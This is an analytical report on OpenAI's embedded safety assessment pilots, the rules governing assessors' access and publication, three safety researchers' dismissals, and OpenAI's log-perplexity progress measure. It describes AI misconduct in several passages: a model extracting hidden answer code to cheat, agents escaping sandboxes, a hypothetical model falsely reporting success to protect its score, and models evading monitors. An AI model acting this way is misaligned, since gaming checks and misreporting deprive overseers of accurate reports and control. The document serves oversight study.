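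The assessment covers a single run, so it provides little evidence about models that OpenAI trains in other ways. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of how well OpenAI's monitoring works.

METR published its earlier findings about OpenAI in August and about Anthropic in November, and will probably publish a report on this work too. Working at two competing laboratories is an advantage because METR can use what it learns at one to decide what to look for at the other, as far as its confidentiality duties allow. The essay on training-run assessments argues that outside evaluators can build expertise by studying several developers.

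### Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is focusing mainly on OpenAI's tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, says that its staff will review the breadth and quality of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests, to learn how well they capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A developer that reports low rates of deception is relying on its tests to catch it. The tests may miss deception if the model recognises them as tests, if the situations are too simple, or if the grader overlooks a subtle lie.

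Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and its team will work on site. Transluce negotiated access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. Its staff can read the models' raw chains of thought, a selection of the alignment tests, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can also run some of their own tests and tools on the available models. If Transluce's tests provoke deception in a model that passed OpenAI's tests, that would be fairly direct evidence of a gap in OpenAI's testing.

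A reviewer who sees only some of the tests can't say much about the whole collection, particularly if the owner picked the better ones. Transluce can ask for more as it goes along, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the Transluce employees who take part. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, the term Altman used in September.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offered compensation to all its assessors, that some declined it, and that payment never depended on the results. An unpaid assessor has less reason to please the company, but Transluce still has future work to lose. It and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment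 in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. The details are not final, and OpenAI could still withdraw.

Transluce will publish a report and has editorial control over it, subject to redactions and to limits on what it can reveal about unreleased models.

### Goodfire

Goodfire is a startup that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Tests and chains of thought show only what a model does and writes. Interpretability researchers hope to find the causes of its behaviour inside the model, including those that never appear in its written reasoning.

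Goodfire previously worked for Ai2, an American AI research institute. Ai2 publishes its post-training data and code, so Goodfire could compare a finished model's behaviour with the examples that shaped it. Goodfire predicted how training would change the model, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes without giving up the broader gains from training. If it could do the same at OpenAI, staff might be able to find out which training tasks taught agents to cheat.

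The work is mainly meant to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience and will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some findings as the collaboration progresses. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomed the extra help with interpretability.

OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other leaders spoke with the startup several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* described the talks as covering "a possible acquisition or partnership". Altman was particularly interested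 in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reporting, Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable another way.

Goodfire refused more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which suggests that its leaders care about staying independent. But it is still an odd choice of independent evaluator, because OpenAI recently tried to buy it and its owners could profit from a later sale. Its backers also include Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. These ties make Goodfire's public assessment of OpenAI's safety less credible, though they do not make its research less useful to OpenAI.

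### How independent the assessments are

Apollo, METR and Transluce are doing work close to independent audits. Each is checking something OpenAI could be wrong about, and Apollo and Transluce have committed to public reports. Goodfire's work resembles contract research, since it mainly helps OpenAI improve its models. OpenAI's announcement describes all four as independent evaluators, which blurs this difference.

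| Organisation | Main question | Announced scope | Planned output | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Two public reports | Independent assessment |
| METR | What misaligned behaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss? | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Probably a public report | Independent assessment |
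| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December | One public report | Independent assessment, unpaid |
| Goodfire | What inside a model explains its behaviour? | Analysis of model internals and training runs | Findings for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public | Contracted research |

Even the three independent assessments fall short of a financial audit, in which the auditor applies an established standard and usually has a legal right to see the company's books. OpenAI agreed the scope with each organisation and controls what that organisation sees. Mowshowitz still considered all four good choices and was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible partners.

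Another gap is that none of the four organisations focuses mainly on sandboxes or access controls. Constantin reported that OpenAI had said in September that it wanted outsiders to test both. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that some of the work is about preventing models from misbehaving and some is about catching them when they do. Prevention and detection both failed at OpenAI in the summer, but so did the sandbox. METR could find every instance of cheating in a training run without learning whether the next agent that tries to reach the internet will succeed.

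By early December, none of the four had published results from these assessments. If Transluce started on schedule, its six weeks will end in mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March, though its report on training incentives could appear before then.

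## The rules on access and publication, and the dispute over them

How much the assessors can report in 2027 depends on what OpenAI shows them and what they are allowed to publish. OpenAI announced shared protocols for defining the work, the secure site, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. It also made a separate agreement with each organisation, and the terms differ. Transluce and Apollo have explained theirs in the most detail.

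### Access, staff and the secure site

OpenAI decides what an assessor may see based on the question the assessor has agreed to study. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company promises "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the engineers responsible. An assessor mostly has to name the question before seeing the material, while an OpenAI researcher can browse first. This arrangement works well enough for checking a known claim but is awkward for finding a problem that nobody has thought of.

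Transluce has promised to report publicly what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A refusal could therefore embarrass OpenAI, which is about the only pressure Transluce can apply. But the refusal would be disclosed in the final report, too late to help Transluce's work.

OpenAI can screen Transluce's embedded staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems before approving them. Any company would want to do this before giving outsiders access to its unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use the screening to keep out a researcher it considers too hostile, and Transluce has promised to publish only refusals of access, not refusals of staff.

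The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI supplies the devices Transluce uses. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper published on 21 September by a nonprofit that studies AI governance, argues that embedding allows deeper access under stronger security controls. For example, a company may let outsiders read its training data on a company laptop even if it would never email them the data. The drawback is that OpenAI may be able to see what assessors are looking into on its equipment before they report it.

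OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually requires people to wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. Without one, an assessor's employee who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to assess it leniently. People do move between these organisations; Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher whose work interested Altman, came from OpenAI.

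Some assessors have their own rules. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee but refuses work if the fee depends on the result. It takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and it keeps employees with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules resemble those of ordinary auditing, in which the client also pays, but they don't stop an assessor from wanting another contract.

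### Conversations with employees

Employees can tell an assessor about things it might not know to ask about, such as a test the company quietly dropped. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reported. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to employees it has not yet approved. That helps an assessor reach a particular engineer, but it doesn't let an unapproved engineer raise a concern without the company knowing.

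Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish a finding from a permitted conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms what the employee said (an "attestation") or Apollo has independent grounds for the same finding.

Suppose an engineer mentions that one group of agents ran without monitoring for a week in October. Apollo can check the monitoring records, and if they show the gap, it does not need an attestation. If those records are outside its agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

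The rule has a reasonable case behind it, since employees misremember things or know only part of a story, and a company should not have to answer for every casual remark. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing, and if the managers refuse, the auditors ordinarily cannot give the accounts a clean opinion. Apollo's right to report a refusal could work similarly if Apollo reports it prominently and readers treat it as a warning. The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether to confirm statements that may embarrass it.

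### Redaction and escalation

As recently as June, at least one outside report needed OpenAI's approval before publication. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its public summary. METR still reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published these findings on 26 June, 13 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI therefore allowed an unflattering result to be published, but readers could not know whether it had asked METR to leave anything else out.

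The November terms give assessors more freedom. Transluce keeps editorial control, though OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That last category covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. Similar wording let Anthropic remove much of the evidence from METR's November report.

Apollo has a protection that Transluce does not mention. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". If Apollo finds, for example, that training rewarded models for evading a monitor, OpenAI cannot have that finding cut because it looks bad, but it may be able to have Apollo remove the training examples that would convince a sceptical reader. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions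 and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce can also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for responsible disclosure periods, in line with the time for repairs that Ahmad's principles asked for in September.

The most important difference between the two organisations is in what they may publish about internal-only models, which OpenAI uses itself but has not released. Transluce will have access to at least one, but its agreement forbids it to publish results related to any of them. Apollo will also see unreleased models, but its description of its terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, mentions no such ban. A ban would remove a large part of Apollo's second report, which is partly about how models behave when OpenAI uses them internally.

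If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. If that does not settle the matter, Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly, so an executive cannot keep a dispute from the committee. Transluce describes no step in which someone outside OpenAI and its parent would decide the dispute.

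The committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, though OpenAI can limit what the public reads.

### How Transluce would report a deceptive internal model

Suppose that in December a Transluce researcher tests a model that OpenAI uses internally. The model fails a programming task but reports that it succeeded. In its chain of thought, it wrote that admitting the failure would lower its score. This happens in dozens of runs, although the model passed OpenAI's own honesty tests.

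Transluce's team would know of the finding first. It might ask for earlier checkpoints to find out when the behaviour began, and OpenAI would decide whether to provide them. The team would probably tell its contact at OpenAI quite soon, because the company needs to fix the model and the tests. At the latest, OpenAI would learn of the finding from its advance copy of the report. The Safety and Security Committee would get the full account, including anything OpenAI wanted to keep from the public.

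If an internal-only model deceived its testers, the public would learn almost nothing about it. Transluce could not report the deception, even without naming the model, because the ban covers all results related to internal-only models. It could publish its findings about released models and explain that its agreement excluded the others. It could also list the checkpoints it had asked for and say whether OpenAI refused.

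Transluce would have trouble hinting at what it had found. A statement that it could not publish results about an internal-only model would read the same even if the model had behaved perfectly. If Transluce wrote that the ban had hidden something important, readers would guess that the result was bad, and OpenAI could object that Transluce had in effect published it. Transluce would probably settle for bland wording, so bland wording would not be a sign that the model had behaved well.

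The finding could still come out indirectly. If Transluce ran the same test on a released model and that model also deceived its testers, Transluce could report that, subject to redaction. Transluce has not said whether it could publish its earlier results on the internal model if OpenAI later released that model.

The ban matters because an internal model can harm people who have never used it. One of the two models in OpenAI's July hacking tests was unreleased. Under Transluce's terms, a warning about that model would have gone to OpenAI and the committee but not to Hugging Face.

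### The dispute over employee-level access

The pilots do not give assessors the access that Altman promised in September. The clearest evidence is that Transluce rejects both "employee-level" and "employee-like" as descriptions of its access. Transluce gains nothing by understating its access, so its account is strong evidence.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access had a very narrow scope and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She objected that none of them could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Monitoring records can show that a monitor raised an alert, but the messages might show that three people saw it and decided to ignore it. Von Arx also argued that employees help an investigator find blind spots, which are hard to plan for because nobody knows in advance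 where they are.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed by early October, wrote that embedded auditing will work only if assessors can see what OpenAI's staff see, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows what investigators need. He also has an obvious grievance, but he agrees with Transluce on whether the access is employee-level.

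Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion and also noted that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI plausibly meets the accord, whose terms are looser than the pledge's. Citing only the weaker promise makes it look as though OpenAI is retreating from the stronger one. He hoped that this impression was wrong and that the pilots would lead to something better.

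OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", chosen because they matter most for assessing the relevant safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Nobody had imposed a binding standard, but several groups had published proposals in September. By mid-October Anthropic had admitted METR's team on much broader terms, and OpenAI could have done something similar.

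The disagreement is partly about what an embedded assessor is for. An assessor who only checks particular claims may need no more than a well-chosen set of checkpoints and records, and could find access to Slack mostly a distraction. But an assessor who is meant to discover what the company has overlooked can't do that well if the company chooses the material. The summer's incidents support the broader role, because OpenAI failed to notice its agents' second escape and so was unlikely to have written a claim about it.

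Narrow access also makes some claims much easier to disprove than to confirm. Apollo is assessing whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt would disprove OpenAI's claim, but finding none in the records Apollo received would not confirm it, because an attempt might appear in a record Apollo never received. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

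Apollo could say this in public because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limitations of its work. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. They have already proved useful, since NPR's account of the restrictions on employee conversations came from Apollo's disclosures. An assessor that can say its access was poor is far better than one that has to pretend it was good. These rights do not provide the missing records, but together with the protection for unfavourable findings and the unredacted report to the committee, they make it hard for OpenAI to use the pilots as a simple endorsement.

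### The terms measured against outside standards

Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked for assessors to have access equivalent to that of a company's "highly privileged employees". This included the systems, data, tools and physical spaces available to senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, as well as candid one-on-one conversations with relevant employees. The letter allowed exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

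OpenAI's pilots miss several of the letter's conditions:

- **Access.** OpenAI selects the material, and Apollo needs its approval to speak freely with an employee.
- **Redaction.** The signatories would permit redactions only through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's terms cover non-public information in general, and Transluce mentions no time limit.
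- **Independence.** An embedded organisation should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Goodfire, which OpenAI recently considered buying, is the doubtful case.

The pilots do better on access to the board. The signatories had asked for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with bodies like the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can approach that committee and will send it everything.

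Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, as did its chief scientist and its head of governance. Two months later, Transluce accepted weaker terms than those in the letter. Its leaders may well have judged that six weeks of limited access would be more useful than none. Transluce did publish the shortcomings, and it will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Still, if respected assessors accept weak terms, other laboratories have less reason to offer better ones.

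GovAI examines seven design questions for an embedded assessment. It recommends that assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that they have clear ways to escalate problems.

| Design question | What OpenAI's pilots provide | How this compares with GovAI's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mainly alignment and monitoring | Neglects security controls and permissions for internal agents, one of GovAI's three priority areas |
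| Information gathering | Selected models, data and documents, with limited access to staff | Falls short of employee-like access |
| Duration | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Not continuous |
| Timing | During training and internal use | Fits GovAI's aim of looking beyond tests just before release |
| Terms of engagement | OpenAI controls access and approves Transluce's staff | Leaves the assessed company with most of the control |
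| Disclosure | One report from Transluce and two from Apollo, with redactions | Apollo's pace would be quarterly or better, but only while its pilot lasts |
| Escalation | Transluce can go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee | A clear route, though an internal one |

The pilot's short duration is probably its most serious shortfall. OpenAI trains new models all the time, so a report on one set of checkpoints gets old quickly. An assessor who leaves in January can't assess a model that starts training in February. But GovAI urged companies to begin now and offered its recommendations as a starting point, so a short pilot fits its advice if longer assessments follow.

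Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, dated 30 September 2026, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly. Apollo's work at OpenAI closely follows that design.

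Access is the obvious problem. The day before it published these principles, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access", but it now works at OpenAI under what it calls "scoped rules of access". By Apollo's own standard, this is not yet a full embedded evaluation, and Apollo seems to agree, since it announced "a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations". It does have more resources, with six people for four months, compared with the three days it had with GPT-6 Astra.

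The effect of the findings is harder to judge. Transluce does not list any requirement that OpenAI delay a model, retrain it or even reply to a report. The committee could insist on changes after reading the unredacted findings, but Transluce does not say that the public would find out.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, six weeks before the pilots began to emerge publicly, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Journal later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the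 trust its work depends on. It did not say what they had shared or with whom.

The researchers responded in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

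OpenAI disputed this on 9 October, saying that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have assigned Korbak to talk to METR, and he may still have told it something that a policy required him to keep confidential. The policy may also have been too vague for anyone in his job to be sure of following it. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what he sent and which rule OpenAI thinks he broke. Korbak named METR in his own case, but the public accounts do not say that Balesni or Wang sent it anything, so some summaries of the affair overstate its role.

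The dismissals are relevant to the November rules because METR is assessing OpenAI again, and both it and the other assessors need employees to speak candidly. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their firing had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

A list of approved employees could help, since people on it at least know they may talk. The attestation rule may have the opposite effect, because when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something an employee said, OpenAI learns that somebody said it and can often work out who. In their letter, published before the dismissals became public, the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories asked for protection against retaliation for evaluators, but not for the employees who talk to them.

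## OpenAI's published measure of model progress

On 22 November, six days after OpenAI named its four assessors and before any of them had reported, Pachocki (2026) disclosed the log-perplexity of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI had tracked it privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the number shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. He wants laboratories to use it when they agree on limits to development.

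### How log-perplexity works

Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probabilities add up to 1. Pretraining adjusts the model to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next.

To measure the result, researchers take text that the model did not train on and look up the probability it gave to each actual next token. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

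log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the text is a line of code, "return total / count", that splits into four tokens. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| / | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| count | 0.80 | 0.22 |

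The penalties add up to 3.22, so the log-perplexity is 3.22 divided by 4, or about 0.80. The perplexity is about 2.24, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Confident mistakes raise the log-perplexity sharply. If the model had given the division sign a probability of only 0.01, that penalty would rise to 4.61 and the log-perplexity to 1.73.

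Raschka uses the natural logarithm, the usual choice in machine learning, and the conversions below assume it. With base-2 logarithms, the example would be 1.16 instead of 0.80. But changing the base multiplies every model's figure by the same factor, so it would not change the shape of OpenAI's curve.

The text has to be new to the model, because a model that had memorised a passage would predict it almost perfectly without having learned anything general. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has used code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Private code suits this purpose because the training data is less likely to include copies of it from the web.

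Pachocki's case for the measure starts from data compression. A good compressor gives shorter codes to data it predicts well, so better prediction means smaller files. With ideal compression, program code would take about 1.43 bits per token at a log-perplexity of 0.99 and 1.10 bits at 0.76, a reduction of 23%. To predict a program well, a model has to learn its syntax and, for the harder tokens, something about what the program is meant to do. Pachocki sees this learning as the main source of intelligence in modern AI, and other methods as mostly ways of "harnessing" it.

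The measurement applies to a base model, which is the model after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measurement does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's curve in reply to Pachocki's.

### The figures OpenAI published

OpenAI gave figures for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the 2026 models. Its chart also shows an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the levels that Pachocki singled out, and *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports what he associated with some of them.

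| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, and the point at which chain-of-thought reasoning became productive |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which he expects |

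The typical probability that a model gave to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) rose only from 37% at GPT-3.5's level to 47% at a loss of 0.76. A modest fall in average loss can come from a large improvement on the difficult tokens, because even weak models easily predict much of any program, such as closing brackets.

In the window where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, a model would be about as uncertain as someone calling a coin toss. The match with a coin toss is a coincidence of this dataset, because the same model would have a different score on a different text or with a different way of splitting the text into tokens.

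Most of the improvement after GPT-4 came late. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the figure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Sustained improvement began with GPT-5.3. The figure had fallen substantially by GPT-6.2, and it was lower still for the internal model.

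Raschka took the chart as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, which is right for 2026. For most of the previous three years, however, OpenAI's figures look very much like a plateau, and the company's progress came mainly from post-training.

### Whether capability follows the number

Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models improve, while perplexity has remained informative. Log-perplexity can still distinguish between two models that both answer every question on a school mathematics test correctly, because there is nearly always some token that a better model would have predicted with more confidence.

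Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When the loss (log-perplexity) reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in staff Slack threads. The models' abilities had changed abruptly after a smooth decline in the loss.

Pachocki expects something similar in AI research itself. He wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. He gave that date for the advances, not for reaching 0.68 to 0.70. Better pretraining methods would lower the loss faster, but either forecast could be right without the other.

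Pretraining loss also matters for supervision. Huxiu reports that in research OpenAI published on 10 November, models got better at complex reasoning without a written chain of thought as their pretraining loss fell. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought, so a lower loss may mean that models are more capable and that monitors can see less of their reasoning. This gives Pachocki a reason to watch the loss even if it measures ability imperfectly.

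His account of the past is still easier to accept than his forecast. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that nobody predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the chart. OpenAI matched the levels to abilities it had already seen. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an extrapolation from a handful of earlier jumps, without a theory of why the next jump should come there or what it would involve.

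There is also good evidence that capability can rise a long way while the measure stays the same. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, but in Kaplan's figures GPT-4o scores 127 on a capability index and o1 scores 142.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a later reasoning model, o3, reached 149 with roughly the same loss. Much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so the measure does not capture one of the main ways its models improved between 2023 and 2025.

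Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much this measure misses. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each, he measured the base model's log-perplexity and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts the score from the log-perplexity and the release date.

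The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² of 0.90). It predicts that a model will score 6.9 points higher than one released a year earlier with an equally good base model. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. So progress at a fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast as overall progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

This supports a weaker version of Pachocki's claim. Log-perplexity helps predict capability, but a large part of recent progress happened without an improvement in log-perplexity. The sample has only nineteen models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 suggests the gap among closed models can be at least as wide.

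### METR's analysis of the 2026 acceleration

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR, one of OpenAI's four assessors, published an analysis of how quickly the number has been falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots OpenAI's models by release date and fits two straight line segments to them. This method finds the breakpoint and two slopes that leave the smallest errors, which shows whether the trend changed and roughly when.

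Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until the trend broke in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Cotra and colleagues left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit, presumably because it has no release date.

At the new rate, the measure would fall by about 0.12, compared with 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, over the nine months from February to mid-November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

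That step is also a reason to be careful with the earlier rate. At 0.022 a year, a fall of 0.08 would take more than three and a half years, but OpenAI went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 within roughly a year. The earlier segment averages a quick drop and a long flat stretch, and its slope depends on how much weight each gets. METR now puts the acceleration at roughly four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The acceleration is clear across that range, but the figure of seven is less exact than it looks.

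A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in capability. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the corresponding time, which is evidence against the view that loss and intelligence move together.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation on 5 December. A model can do better on a hard problem because it predicts each token better, or because it makes better use of a long answer, for example by trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. Models can write at length on both indices, so the indices capture both kinds of progress, whereas log-perplexity captures only the first.

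On this account, the indices could have risen steadily while the source of the progress changed. OpenAI's reasoning models would first have gained from longer answers while pretraining barely improved, and pretraining would then have supplied more of the improvement in 2026. The scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit the first half of this account well. The researchers present the account as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

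### Possible causes of the break

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that public information accounts for most of the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas together and use computing power it had previously been unable to use.

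The dates fit this explanation. Spud appeared close to METR's breakpoint, and gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which is enough time for another large training run of three or four months. If this is the whole explanation, the steep fall should be temporary, because OpenAI can use up two years of stored research only once. gw called this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticised METR for leaving it out.

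AI assistance is a more worrying possibility, because if it grew into recursive self-improvement, the rate of progress could stay high or increase. According to Huxiu, one OpenAI researcher who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra said that key insights came from discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent, and another said that an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI has also reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

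But AI assistance is a poor explanation for the start of the break, because OpenAI must have done most of the research behind a model released in February or March earlier, when its agents were considerably weaker. Assistance could more plausibly have helped sustain the fall through the summer and autumn. The two explanations could both be true, and OpenAI's figures alone do not show how much each contributed.

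Anthropic's curve is some evidence against an explanation that applies only to OpenAI. METR found that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That is roughly what one would expect if both companies had sped up and OpenAI was also making up for earlier slow progress. Anthropic measured its models on a different dataset, so the shapes of the two curves can be compared but their values can't.

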